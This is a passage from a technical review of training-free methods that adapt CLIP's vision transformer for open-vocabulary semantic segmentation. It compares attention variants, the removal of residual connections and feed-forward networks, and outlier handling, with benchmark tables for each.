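| K-means, heads together | 43.0 | 30.3 | 13.9 | 47.5 |
| K-means, each head separately | 44.1 | 31.0 | 14.3 | 48.3 |
| GEM | 46.2 | 32.6 | 15.7 | 50.9 |

When run separately for each head, K-means comes within about three points of GEM on every dataset without using self-self attention. This is good evidence that grouping similar patches is what matters, and that attention is one of several ways to do it. However, GEM does not require choosing $K$, and it processes 37 images per second, compared with at most three for K-means.

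Clustering doesn't explain why the map changes sign, however, because perfectly grouped patches with the wrong relation to the text would give a clean but inverted map. Bousselham and colleagues measured how similar an object's patches are to one another, compared with patches outside it, and found that unmodified CLIP separates the two groups about as well as GEM. The two methods differ much more in how the groups relate to the text. In CLIP, background patches are closer than object patches to the object's name, and in GEM the order is reversed.

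GEM's second path changes the grouping and also leaves out the ordinary attention and feed-forward outputs of the blocks it covers. With ViT-B/16 on VOC, a path over the last four blocks scores 45.5, and one over the last two scores 43.8. A path over the last block alone scores 4.8, less than half the score of unmodified CLIP, even though it uses the same normalized ensemble. It differs from the two-block path mainly in that it starts with the ordinary output of block 11 included. Much of GEM's gain must therefore come from leaving out the ordinary block outputs.

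In this test, including the feed-forward networks lowers the four-block path's score from 45.5 to 42.1 but raises the one-block path's score from 4.8 to 26.2.

### Does the projection have to bring patches closer?

Bousselham and colleagues add a mathematical condition to the clustering account. The Lipschitz constant $C$ of a projection is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two vectors, and it equals the largest singular value of the projection's matrix:

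$$\lVert W x_1-W x_2\rVert\le C\,\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert$$

They argue that $C$ must be below 1, so that the projection pulls similar patches closer together, but not so small that unrelated patches mix. In the models they analysed, $C$ averaged 0.51 for the value projection, 0.63 for the key and 0.66 for the query.

GEM's normalization undermines this argument. Multiplying the projection used for the comparison by 10 raises a constant of 0.51 to 5.1, so the projection no longer has to bring patches closer. But every projected vector becomes ten times as long and keeps its direction, so dividing by its length gives the same $p_i$ as before. The temperature doesn't change either, because it depends on the lengths of the tokens before projection. All the attention weights stay the same, so $C<1$ can't be a requirement for GEM to form clusters.

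Without normalization, scaling the projection by a constant changes how sharp the attention is. Multiplying the projection by 10 multiplies every dot product by 100, which concentrates the softmax on the largest ones. Dividing the temperature by 100 would do the same, so a constant of 1 has no special role.

Shrinking all distances equally wouldn't separate objects anyway. A projection that halves every distance brings two dog patches closer together, but it also brings the grass closer to them by the same factor. To help with grouping, a projection has to shrink differences within an object more than differences between objects, which its largest singular value doesn't measure.

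*The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2025) proves that clusters can form without any projection. In its simplified model, tokens have length 1 and are compared directly, which is equivalent to using a projection with $C=1$. In three or more dimensions, from almost every starting position and at any temperature, all the tokens eventually converge to a single point, though they can first spend a long time in several separate clusters. *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (2023) also found that tokens gather around a few leading ones in a related model without layer normalization.

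Rigollet's model describes tokens that move continuously for an unlimited time, while GEM applies only a few steps, so the theorem doesn't predict GEM's scores. It may help explain why more steps aren't always better. GEM has to stop while there are still several clusters, because if all the patches converged to one point, they would all have the same score and the map would be blank.

### NACLIP: a preference for nearby patches

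SCLIP and GEM don't use the positions of patches to determine which ones share information. Hajimiri, Ben Ayed and Dolz (2024), in *Pay Attention to Your Neighbours*, argue that this is a mistake for segmentation, because adjacent patches usually belong to the same object even if they look different. In one of their images, SCLIP labels a cat's eyes differently from its fur, while their method, NACLIP (Neighbour-Aware CLIP), labels the whole cat correctly. They also show that SCLIP's attention can follow an object from one patch but not from a neighbouring patch on the same object.

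Their other objection to SCLIP concerns outliers. Wang and colleagues expected each patch to attend most to itself, but SCLIP, like CLIP Surgery, compares vectors without normalizing them. Patch $i$ therefore gives more key-key weight to patch $j$ than to itself whenever

$$\lVert k_j\rVert\cos\theta_{ij}>\lVert k_i\rVert$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between their keys. Suppose a patch has a key of length 8 and an outlier has one of length 40, at an angle of 60 degrees. In a head with 64 channels, the scaled dot product is 8 for the patch with itself and 20 for the patch with the outlier. The softmax then gives the outlier about 160,000 times as much weight. Other patches can be drawn to the same outlier, which would bring back the problem that SCLIP was meant to solve.

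NACLIP compares keys with keys and adds a bonus for nearby patches before the softmax. If $c_i$ is the position of patch $i$ on the grid, the weights are

$$a_{ij}=\operatorname*{softmax}_j\left(\frac{k_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d}+\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert c_i-c_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\right)$$

The added term is a Gaussian centred on the patch. Hajimiri and colleagues chose $\sigma=5$ before testing alternatives. They chose it because 37 patches then get a bonus of at least 0.8, which seemed a reasonable neighbourhood on CLIP's usual grid of 196 patches.

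The preference for neighbours is fairly weak. With $\sigma=5$, the bonus is 1 for the patch itself, 0.98 for an adjacent patch, 0.61 at a distance of five patches and 0.14 at ten. An adjacent patch therefore gets about 2.3 times as much weight as a patch ten away whose key is equally similar.

The Gaussian also doesn't solve the outlier problem, because NACLIP leaves the keys unnormalized and the Gaussian can change the ratio of two weights by a factor of at most $e$, about 2.7. In the example above, the outlier would still get about 60,000 times as much weight as the patch itself. GEM's normalization deals with outliers directly.

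Hajimiri and colleagues describe a query as what a patch looks for and a key as what it represents. They argue for using keys because segmentation should group patches by what they represent. Another advantage is that training fitted the key projection to patches.

NACLIP also removes two parts of the last block, the residual connection and the feed-forward network. The block's output becomes simply

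$$z_i=W_o\sum_j a_{ij}v_j$$

followed by the usual final normalization and projection. Hajimiri and colleagues drop the feed-forward network because training fitted it to image-level tasks. They drop the residual connection because it would give too much importance to the previous block's output compared with the new attention.

### How much NACLIP adds

Hajimiri and colleagues evaluated NACLIP with the same image and window sizes as SCLIP. The table shows their comparison for ViT-B/16, in mIoU, without later refinement of the outlines. The table omits GEM because its developers tested it on fewer datasets and with different settings.

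| Dataset | CLIP | MaskCLIP | SCLIP | NACLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC21 | 18.6 | 43.4 | 59.1 | 58.9 |
| PASCAL Context, with background | 7.8 | 23.2 | 30.4 | 32.2 |
| COCO-Object | 6.5 | 20.6 | 30.5 | 33.2 |
| VOC20 | 49.1 | 74.9 | 80.4 | 79.7 |
| Cityscapes | 6.7 | 24.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| PASCAL Context, 59 classes | 11.2 | 26.4 | 34.2 | 35.2 |
| ADE20K | 3.2 | 11.9 | 16.1 | 17.4 |
| COCO-Stuff | 5.7 | 16.7 | 22.4 | 23.3 |
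| Average | 13.6 | 30.3 | 38.2 | 39.4 |

NACLIP scores 1.2 points higher than SCLIP on average. Its lead is largest on Cityscapes, and it scores slightly lower than SCLIP on both versions of VOC. With a refinement step that adjusts the labels to the pixels, the averages rise to 42.5 for NACLIP and 40.1 for SCLIP.

The preference for neighbours accounts for only a small part of NACLIP's gain over unmodified CLIP. With the residual connection and feed-forward network in place, adding the Gaussian to key-key attention raises the average from 25.4 to 27.9, and a version that uses distance alone scores 25.9. Removing that connection and network raises the average from 27.9 to 39.4.

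This ablation also makes SCLIP's results harder to explain. Hajimiri and colleagues report 36.0 on VOC21 with key-key attention in an otherwise unmodified last block, while Wang and colleagues report 58.4 for what should be nearly the same model. Both groups used the same image and window sizes, so those can't account for the difference.

Later comparisons can exaggerate NACLIP's lead. *Test-Time Prototype Adaptation for Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (2026) lists averages of 38.2 for SCLIP and 43.0 for NACLIP, but six of the eight NACLIP scores include refinement and none of the SCLIP scores do. *DINOde* (2026) gives 29.9 for SCLIP and 36.5 for NACLIP, both without refinement. Its SCLIP score of 44.0 on VOC21 is close to SCLIP's known score with ViT-L/14, so the comparison may use the larger encoder.

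### Larger encoders

SCLIP performs much worse with ViT-L/14 than with ViT-B/16. Its average across the eight benchmarks falls from 38.2 to 26.2, calculated from the scores that *TraceCLIP* lists. Hajimiri and colleagues compared all three methods on VOC21 and PASCAL Context with 59 classes, and the table gives the average across these two benchmarks.

| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
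| SCLIP, with refinement | 48.9 | 36.4 | −12.5 |
| GEM, without refinement | 39.4 | 36.6 | −2.8 |
| NACLIP, with refinement | 51.3 | 47.2 | −4.1 |

GEM's score drops less than NACLIP's, although Hajimiri and colleagues call NACLIP the most robust of the three methods. They also say that NACLIP beats GEM by more than 10 points with every encoder. With ViT-B/16, removing refinement lowers NACLIP's average to 47.1 and its lead over GEM from 11.9 to 7.7 points.

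Of the three methods, only SCLIP keeps the whole last block, and its results drop the most when the encoder changes to ViT-L/14. MaskCLIP, which almost certainly keeps the whole block too, also collapsed with ViT-L/14. This fits Lan and colleagues' explanation that the residual connection does more damage in the larger model.

### The methods compared

Researchers still build on these designs. *MARS-CLIP* (2026), for example, adds a bonus to key-key attention as NACLIP does, but computes the bonus from colours and from attention in earlier blocks. *Test-Time Prototype Adaptation for Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* adds a correction to existing methods, which raises SCLIP's score by 3.7 points and NACLIP's by 3.1.

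The table lists what each method changes in ViT-B/16. It includes ClearCLIP, which removes the same parts as NACLIP but uses query-query attention and no Gaussian.

| Method | Attention weights for the patches | Blocks changed | Parts removed from the patches' path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | Query-key | None | None |
| MaskCLIP | Each patch attends only to itself | 12 | Query-key attention only |
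| CLIP Surgery | Value-value | 7–12, on a second path | Feed-forward networks of those blocks |
| SCLIP | Query-query plus key-key | 12 | None |
| GEM | Mean of query-query, key-key and value-value, all normalized | 9–12, on a second path | Feed-forward networks of those blocks |
| NACLIP | Key-key with a Gaussian bonus for nearby patches | 12 | Residual connection and feed-forward network |
| ClearCLIP | Query-query | 12 | Residual connection and feed-forward network |

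## ClearCLIP: removing the residual connection and feed-forward network

In 2024, Lan and colleagues argued that most of the noise in CLIP's patch maps comes from the residual connection, contrary to the view that query-key attention is the main cause. They argued that the attention output is fairly good even with the original weights. Their method, ClearCLIP, keeps only that output.

The idea came partly from results on ViT-L/14. On COCO-Stuff, all the usual replacements for query-key attention improved ViT-B/16, but query-query and key-key attention made ViT-L/14 worse. The residual vectors were also much longer in ViT-L/14, and the kinds of attention that produced longer outputs tended to score higher. Lan and colleagues inferred that better attention helps only if the residual is short enough not to dominate the attention output.

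The link between output length and score is weak evidence for this, because averaging vectors that point in different directions produces a shorter vector. For example, the average of (2, 0) and (0, 2) has length 1.41, though both have length 2. Attention that mixes fewer unlike patches will therefore tend to produce both longer outputs and better maps, regardless of the residual's effect.

### Each part on its own

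A more direct test is to split the sum $u_i=x_i+o_i$ into the block's input $x_i$, which the residual connection carries, and the attention output $o_i$. Lan and colleagues segmented COCO-Stuff with the sum and with each part alone, using ViT-B/16 and the original query-key weights:

| Vector compared with the text | mIoU (%) |
|---|---|
| Sum, $x_i+o_i$ | 4.4 |
| Residual, $x_i$ | 0.01 |
| Attention output, $o_i$ | 11.6 |

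Removing the residual connection more than doubles the score with the attention weights unchanged, so the weights can't be the only problem. They still matter, since switching to query-query attention raises the score of the attention output alone to 23.9.

The residual alone scores lower than random labels, which would score about 0.3 if all 171 classes covered equal areas. Giving every patch the same label would score much lower than random labels, because the overlap would be zero for every class but one. If that class covered 1.7% of the pixels, the mean would be 1.7/171, or 0.01. So the residual alone probably assigns almost every patch to one or a few classes.

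### A few very large channels

Each patch vector in ViT-B/16 has 768 channels. Lan and colleagues found that a few of these grow as the vectors pass through the blocks, until the highest value in the residual is nearly 90 times that in the early blocks. They argue that the patch vectors then all point in nearly the same direction, so cosine similarity barely distinguishes them.

To measure this, they treat all the numbers in a layer's patch grid as one long list and apply a softmax to it. With $n$ patches and $D$ channels, the normalized entropy is

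$$H(X)=-\frac{1}{\log(nD)}\sum_{i,c}p_{ic}\log p_{ic},\qquad p_{ic}=\frac{e^{X_{ic}}}{\sum_{m,k}e^{X_{mk}}}$$

The entropy is 1 if all the values are equal and close to 0 if a few values dominate. In CLIP, the entropy of the attention output stays near 1 in every layer, while the entropy of the residual and of the sum falls almost to 0 from the middle layers on. In a DINO model of the same size, trained on images alone, the entropy hardly changes between layers, and the highest values usually stay below 10.

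The entropy adds little to the maximum values. A grid of 196 patches has 150,528 numbers. If one is 5 and the rest are 0, the entropy is 1.00, but it falls to 0.00 if that number is 20. The entropy also doesn't show whether a channel is large in every patch or in only one. That difference matters because a few extreme patches wouldn't make all the others point the same way.

Other evidence suggests that the large channels are shared across patches, at least in ViT-B/16. Lan and colleagues found that a few channels had far higher averages than the rest. Wang, Yan and Kang (2025), in *Rethinking the Global Knowledge of CLIP in Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation*, traced such a channel to the feed-forward networks. From the middle blocks on, the weights that write to one channel are much larger than the others, which would raise that channel in many patches at once. Shrinking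 those weights when computing the value vectors raised ClearCLIP's average mIoU only from 37.5 to 38.0. ClearCLIP had already dropped the residual connection, so this change had less to correct.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a different pattern in CLIP's ViT-L. Each image produces fewer than four huge values, always in the same channels but only in a few patches. Setting the two largest to zero significantly lowered the model's accuracy on ImageNet, while replacing them with their average over many images made almost no difference, so they act as constants that the model needs. If these were the only large values in ViT-L/14, large values would not explain why all of its patches are hard to tell apart.

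The same work reports massive activations in the ViT-L version of DINOv2, a later model that, like DINO, learned without text. This casts doubt on the explanation from Lan and colleagues, who attribute CLIP's large channels to image-text training, which rewards global features, on the grounds that DINO lacks such channels. Training with captions is therefore not necessary for extreme values, though it may affect how many patches share them.

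### Two patches with one dominant channel

When two patches share a dominant channel, their cosine similarity can be high even if their other channels differ. In an invented example, a dog patch is (40, 3, 0) and a grass patch is (40, 0, 3), so their cosine similarity is 0.994. Without the first channel, they would be (3, 0) and (0, 3), with a similarity of 0.

This alone doesn't produce wrong labels, because a channel that adds the same amount to every text's score leaves the winning class unchanged. The damage comes when the texts differ in the dominant channel. Let the text vectors be (0.1, 1, 0) for "dog" and (0.2, 0, 1) for "grass":

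| Patch | Cosine with "dog" | Cosine with "grass" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog patch | 0.17 | 0.20 | grass |
| Grass patch | 0.10 | 0.27 | grass |
| Dog patch, first channel set to 0 | 1.00 | 0 | dog |
| Grass patch, first channel set to 0 | 0 | 0.98 | grass |

A small difference between the texts, multiplied by 40, affects the label more than the patch's content does, so both patches are labeled "grass". The residual alone seems to have a similar effect, giving almost every patch the same label.

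In a real model, the final layer normalization multiplies each channel by a learned factor, which could shrink the dominant ones before they reach the text comparison. An experiment in the supplement to *ClearCLIP* is therefore more informative than the raw sizes. Lan and colleagues removed the residual's largest channels and averaged the scores over eight datasets:

| Share of the residual's channels removed, largest first | Average mIoU (%) |
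|---|---|
| None | 22.1 |
| 5% | 30.2 |
| 10% | 33.5 |
| 30% | 37.4 |
| 50% | 38.0 |
| 70% | 38.1 |
| 100% (ClearCLIP) | 38.1 |

The top 5% of channels, about 38, account for half of the loss. This supports the explanation, but the damage is not confined to one or two channels. The smallest 30% have no effect. Normalizing the residual, which makes it much shorter, also gives 38.1, so the damage seems to come from the residual's length relative to the attention output.

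### Why the background still wins

The shared channel explains wrong labels better than it explains inverted heat maps. In the example, the map for "dog" is still brighter on the dog (0.17) than on the grass (0.10), so something else must make the grass brighter in an inverted map.

*TraceCLIP* tested the parts of the last block on COCO photographs with known object boxes. One measure is whether the right category's text is the closest to the average of the patch vectors inside a box. The other is the average score for that category inside the box minus the average outside, which is negative when the background scores higher.

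| Vector | Right category, ViT-B/16 (%) | Inside minus outside, ViT-B/16 | Right category, ViT-L/14 (%) | Inside minus outside, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block input (the residual) | 5.2 | −0.013 | 0.9 | −0.014 |
| Attention output | 35.7 | 0.091 | 37.9 | 0.111 |
| Sum of the two | 15.1 | −0.043 | 9.9 | −0.048 |
| After the feed-forward network | 11.3 | −0.042 | 8.7 | −0.048 |

With its original weights, the attention output localizes objects correctly, but adding the residual reverses the sign of the map. The feed-forward network does not change this, and replacing the network's output at every patch with the average over all patches hardly changed the result.

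But the sum is about three times as inverted as the residual, even though the attention output isn't inverted at all, so the residual doesn't simply contribute an inverted map of its own. This can happen because cosine similarity ignores the attention output's length when it is scored alone, but that length matters once the residual is added. Suppose the dog patch's attention output has length 1 and a cosine of 0.3 with "dog", and the grass patch's has length 3 and a cosine of 0.2. Alone, the dog patch scores higher. If both patches have the same long residual, the dog patch gains 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 in the direction of "dog" and the grass patch gains 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so the grass patch scores higher. Comparing the lengths of the attention outputs on and off the objects would show whether this happens in CLIP.

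### Turning up the attention output

Lan and colleagues also varied the balance between the two parts gradually, with a factor $\alpha$:

$$u_i=x_i+\alpha\,o_i$$

ClearCLIP tested values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 100. With every kind of attention, larger values gave much better segmentation, and scores fell sharply when $\alpha$ dropped below 1. Because the final normalization removes differences in overall length, a large $\alpha$ has almost the same effect as shrinking the residual.

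The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the residual connection if the feed-forward network was still in place. That network receives a normalized input, so its output stays about the same size however large $\alpha$ is. At $\alpha=100$, the network's output would be negligible next to the attention output, just as the residual is.

Lan and colleagues use this result to reinterpret SCLIP, whose attention weights sum to 2 for each patch. They describe SCLIP as roughly the case $\alpha=2$ and argue that part of its gain comes from the larger norm of the attention output rather than from better weights.

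Taken literally, ClearCLIP's approximation goes too far, because it replaces both of SCLIP's maps with query-key attention. That would make the choice of attention irrelevant, but query-query attention clearly beats query-key attention in the paper's own tests. The weaker claim, that doubling helps, fits another result. Removing the residual connection and feed-forward network raises SCLIP's average over five datasets only from 35.2 to 37.0, but adds 10.2 points to a block with query-query attention alone. SCLIP would be expected to gain less if doubling had already weakened the residual.

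### The final method

In the last block, ClearCLIP switches to query-query attention and removes the residual connection and the feed-forward network. A patch's output is then $z_i=W_o\sum_j a_{ij}v_j$, as in NACLIP, but with query-query weights and no bonus for nearby patches. Lan and colleagues chose query-query attention because it scored best in most of their tests.

ClearCLIP gives a separate reason for dropping the feed-forward network. Removing it from unmodified CLIP makes little difference, but without the residual connection the network receives only the attention output $o_i$, which is unlike its inputs during training, so its output is more likely to do harm.

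The same changes also improved three related models. With ViT-B/16 encoders, the average score over five datasets rose from 11.4 to 32.7 for BLIP, from 13.8 to 37.9 for OpenCLIP and from 11.0 to 36.4 for MetaCLIP.

ClearCLIP failed on SigLIP, another model that matches images with text. In *Improving Visual Discriminability of CLIP for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation*, Zhou, Jiang and Zhu (2025) found that ClearCLIP's changes lowered SigLIP's average score from 22.1 to 2.3. SigLIP has an extra attention-pooling layer after its last block, and they suspect that the changes disrupt this layer's input. Unlike in CLIP, the last block's patch outputs contribute to SigLIP's image score, so training shaped those outputs, including the part from the residual connection. A residual connection in the last block is therefore not harmful in every image-text model.

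### The larger encoder

If a long residual is the problem, removing it should help most in ViT-L/14. Lan and colleagues compared average mIoU on five datasets without a background class, using SCLIP scores from their own reruns.

| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | 12.6 | 5.4 | −7.2 |
| MaskCLIP | 28.0 | 13.7 | −14.3 |
| SCLIP | 35.2 | 23.6 | −11.6 |
| ClearCLIP | 37.5 | 34.5 | −3.0 |

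ClearCLIP leads SCLIP by 2.3 points with the smaller encoder and by 10.9 with the larger one. Doubling the attention output, as SCLIP does, apparently does not offset a longer residual. Removing the residual connection and feed-forward network from SCLIP raises its ViT-L/14 average to 34.7, slightly above ClearCLIP's.

The residual isn't the only obstacle in ViT-L/14, though. Zohra and colleagues removed the two parts separately while keeping query-key attention, and measured mIoU on PASCAL VOC:

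| Last block | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 13.35 | 6.48 |
| Without the feed-forward network | 13.79 | 7.44 |
| Without the residual connection | 30.41 | 8.33 |
| Without either | 31.30 | 33.98 |

Removing the residual connection gives nearly the whole gain in ViT-B/16, but less than two points in ViT-L/14 unless the feed-forward network is also removed. This fits the idea that the feed-forward network makes the output worse when its input is unfamiliar, and the effect seems far greater in the larger model.

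### What remains unexplained

ClearCLIP still does worse with ViT-L/14 than with ViT-B/16. The score drops only slightly on VOC20, from 80.9 to 80.0, but on PASCAL Context with 59 classes it falls from 35.9 to 29.6. With BLIP, OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP, ClearCLIP also does worse on the larger model. The length of the residual can't be the direct cause, because ClearCLIP removes the residual from the last block.

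One possibility is that the last block of a large model holds less local information. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) reports that in very large DINOv2 models, the residual connection carries an almost finished class token into the last layer, where the patches make only small corrections to it. If the same were true of CLIP's ViT-L/14, training would have put little pressure on the last block's value vectors to describe the patches. But in *TraceCLIP*'s box test, the attention output identified the right category slightly more often in ViT-L/14 than in ViT-B/16, which is evidence against this possibility.

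Averaging over a box hides how well a model distinguishes individual patches from their neighbours, and the larger model does this less well. Zhou, Jiang and Zhu tested how well the cosine similarity of two patches' vectors predicts whether the patches belong to the same class. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the vectors entering the last block scored 0.76 on VOC with ViT-B/16 and 0.71 with ViT-L/14. On ADE20K the scores were 0.72 and 0.64. The score rises through the early layers, then falls over the two layers before the last in ViT-B/16 and the seven before the last in ViT-L/14. ClearCLIP changes only the last block, so it doesn't prevent this decline.

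Their own method, LHT-CLIP, also changes earlier blocks. It gives the residual connection slightly more weight in the blocks where the decline occurs, replaces abnormal patches with the average of their neighbours, and groups patches using attention heads that separate classes well. In those blocks the residual carries forward the more distinct vectors from earlier blocks, so strengthening it there need not contradict ClearCLIP.

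Adding LHT-CLIP to ClearCLIP raises the average over eight datasets from 39.2 with ViT-B/16 and 34.9 with ViT-L/14 to 42.7 with both. The 34.9 matches Lan and colleagues' published scores, which come from larger images, so some of the ViT-L/14 gain may be due to the settings. In a comparison on four datasets that avoids this problem, a last block without the residual connection or feed-forward network scored 27.5 with ViT-B/16 and 25.0 with ViT-L/14. The full method raised these scores to 29.2 and 30.1, putting the larger encoder ahead.

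*TraceCLIP* nearly closes the gap without changing the earlier blocks. It keeps the last block's value vectors and query-query attention but reduces the weights between patches that seem to belong to different classes. On Lan and colleagues' five datasets, it averages 39.8 with ViT-B/16 and 39.0 with ViT-L/14. The larger model's value vectors must therefore be good enough for a score close to the smaller model's. Its weaker point is probably the query-query weights, which are computed from patch vectors that have become too alike. Zohra and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When they used query-key attention and removed both the residual connection and the feed-forward network, ViT-L/14 scored higher than ViT-B/16 on VOC and about the same on PASCAL Context.

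A better classifier still doesn't guarantee a better map. *OV-Stitcher* (2026), another training-free method that uses CLIP's value vectors, compared encoders from several CLIP variants. MetaCLIP's larger encoder beat its smaller one on all six segmentation scores. But MetaCLIP's ViT-B/16 segments images better than DFNCLIP's ViT-B/16 on five of the six, although it classifies them less accurately (72.1% against 76.2%).

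## Taking patch relations from other layers or other models

In ClearCLIP and NACLIP, a patch's output depends only on which value vectors the attention weights average. Many later methods assume that CLIP's last layer does not reliably show which patches belong together, so they take that information from other layers or other models. *MAVISEG* (2026) makes the strongest claim, that the spatial structure has to come from a different model than the one that links images to words.

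*Self-Calibrated CLIP for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Segmentation* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured the last layer's weakness on 2,000 images from ADE20K. It used the same test as Zhou, Jiang and Zhu, which checks whether patches with similar vectors belong to the same class. CLIP's last layer scored 0.66, a middle layer scored 0.76, and DINO scored 0.77. The middle layer comes so close to DINO that a second model may not be necessary.

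### How much a perfect grouping would help

Two groups used human annotations to let each patch attend only to patches of its own class. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *CorrCLIPv2* that this substantially improved the score on COCO-Stuff. The score fell steadily as they let patches of other classes back in, even when they chose the most similar ones. They concluded that patches of other classes contribute noise rather than useful context.

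The effect was much smaller in *Explore the Potential of CLIP for Training-Free Open Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (Shao, Tian and colleagues, 2024). Restricting the attention weights to the annotated regions raised the average mIoU over four datasets from 36.94 to 37.67. The difference may be because Zhang and colleagues start from ClearCLIP's reduced block, while Shao and colleagues don't mention removing the residual connection. If they kept it, it would limit the improvement that better weights can bring to the map.

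### CLIP's own earlier layers

The smallest departure from the original model is to reuse attention from its earlier blocks. Aydın, Çırpar and colleagues (2024), in *ITACLIP*, compute SCLIP's query-query plus key-key weights in the last block and in several middle blocks $M$, then average the two:

$$A=\tfrac12\Big(A^{(12)}+\operatorname*{mean}_{l\in M}A^{(l)}\Big)$$

With refined outlines, ITACLIP scores 27.0 on COCO-Stuff, against 25.7 for NACLIP. But ITACLIP also processes altered copies of each image and adds synonyms or definitions written by a language model, so we can't credit the lead to the middle layers alone.

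ResCLIP also corrects the last block's attention with attention from earlier layers. It averages 41.4 over the eight usual benchmarks, two points more than NACLIP. However, Lee and colleagues note that ResCLIP uses settings tuned separately for each dataset.

Bai and colleagues isolate the effect better. Their method, SC-CLIP, adds a second softmax over the cosine similarity of the patches' middle-layer vectors $x^{\text{mid}}$. Without the usual scaling, the weights are

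$$a_{ij}=\operatorname*{softmax}_j\,(k_i\cdot k_j)+\operatorname*{softmax}_j\,\cos\!\big(x_i^{\text{mid}},x_j^{\text{mid}}\big)$$

The comparison tests different sources of attention weights in the last block, with the block's residual connection and feed-forward network removed. Scores are averaged over five datasets with ViT-B/16.

| Attention weights | Average mIoU (%) |
|---|---|
| Query-query | 37.6 |
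| Key-key | 37.8 |
| Query-query plus key-key | 37.9 |
| Middle-layer similarity | 38.3 |
| Key-key plus middle-layer similarity | 38.8 |

Using the middle layer adds one point to the score of key-key attention. SC-CLIP also averages the patch vectors using middle-layer similarities, before and after the last block, and this adds another 0.8 points. Replacing CLIP's similarities with DINO's in this step gave the same best score, 39.8 on four of the datasets. This is direct evidence that the grouping does not have to come from another model.

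The largest gain in SC-CLIP, 1.6 points, comes from running the last block a second time, on the summed outputs of earlier layers, and adding the result to that of the first run. This gain has little to do with grouping. Adding the earlier outputs directly, without the second run, lowers the score from 39.6 to 9.8, apparently because the last block is needed to make them comparable with text.

### Patches that attract attention from everywhere

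A few abnormal patches may explain why the last layer groups patches so poorly. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) that large vision transformers, including an OpenCLIP model, produce some patch tokens with much higher norms than the rest, mostly in plain background areas. These high-norm tokens carry little information about their own part of the image but a lot about the whole image, so the model seems to reuse them to store this global information. They could also cause the bright background spots that CLIP Surgery removes by subtraction. Adding spare tokens called registers prevents these outliers but requires training.

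Shao and colleagues describe a similar pattern in CLIP. From about the sixth layer to the eleventh, a few "global" patches receive high attention from all the others, and the class token attends mainly to them. This leaves little weight for patches that show the same object. Their method, CLIPtrase, replaces the last block's weights with cosine similarities averaged over the $H$ heads:

$$w_{ij}=\frac{1}{3H}\sum_h\Big[\cos(q_i^h,q_j^h)+\cos(k_i^h,k_j^h)+\cos(v_i^h,v_j^h)\Big]$$

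It then clusters the patches, discards clusters that seem to consist of global patches, and labels each remaining cluster by a vote among its patches. On four datasets, the new weights raise the average from 14.47 to 36.94. Clustering raises it to 38.02, and discarding the global clusters, the only step aimed specifically at global patches, raises it to 38.50.

The published rule for finding global patches also can't work as written. It excludes a patch whose average weight to all patches exceeds its weight to itself. But a vector's cosine similarity with itself is 1, the maximum, so the rule would never exclude anything. The version that produced the half-point gain must have used a different rule.

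Bai and colleagues' SC-CLIP repairs the outliers instead. Just before the last block, it uses an outlier-detection algorithm to pick the ten most unusual of the 196 patches and replaces each with the average of its normal neighbours. This raises the five-dataset average from 36.7 to 37.9. Replacing them with the average of all normal patches lowers it to 36.1, so part of the benefit comes from filling in plausible local content.

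Making the repair at an earlier layer lowers the VOC21 score from 58.2 without any repair to between 8.1 and 45.6, depending on the layer. This fits with later blocks using the information stored in these patches. But self-self attention in earlier blocks lowers scores just as badly, so any change to those blocks may harm CLIP.

Handling outliers helps both methods slightly, but both already use self-self attention. It could help more with the original query-key weights, where outliers should do the most harm.

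### Feedback from the output to the attention

A patch's class scores can also help decide which patches it should attend to. *Plug-in Feedback Self-adaptive Attention in CLIP for Training-free Open-Vocabulary Segmentation* first computes the scores $Y_i$ of each patch for all the class names. It subtracts the scores $Y_i^{\text{uni}}$ that the patch would get if every patch attended equally to all the others, then turns the result into probabilities:

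$$p_i=\operatorname{softmax}\big(Y_i-Y_i^{\text{uni}}\big),\qquad s_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,p_j)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, so $s_{ij}$ is 1 when two patches have identical class probabilities. For each patch, the method keeps only the most similar patches, increases the differences between their similarities, and applies a softmax. The final weights are $(BA+AB+B)/3$, where $A$ is the original weight matrix and $B$ is the one produced by the softmax.

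The table gives average mIoU on eight datasets. The last column uses $B$ alone, which isolates the feedback from the original attention.

| Method | ViT-B/16 | With feedback | ViT-L/14 | With feedback | Feedback weights alone, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaskCLIP | 27.9 | 35.8 | 13.9 | 32.6 | 30.9 |
| SCLIP | 38.2 | 40.6 | 29.0 | 35.0 | 34.5 |
| ClearCLIP | 38.1 | 38.8 | 34.4 | 35.2 | – |
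| ProxyCLIP | 42.3 | 43.3 | 42.9 | 43.6 | 43.5 |

Using only the feedback weights keeps most of the gain, but selecting the right patches is essential. With ViT-B/16, feedback without the selection and sharpening lowers ProxyCLIP's score from 42.3 to 22.6.

Feedback can also reinforce mistakes. If the first pass labels a grass patch "dog", the second groups it with the dog patches. Repeating the process brought no further improvement. The weights also depend on the list of class names. With a single text, every patch has a probability of 1, so all the similarities are equal and the feedback contains no information. The method therefore suits segmentation but not a heat map for one text.

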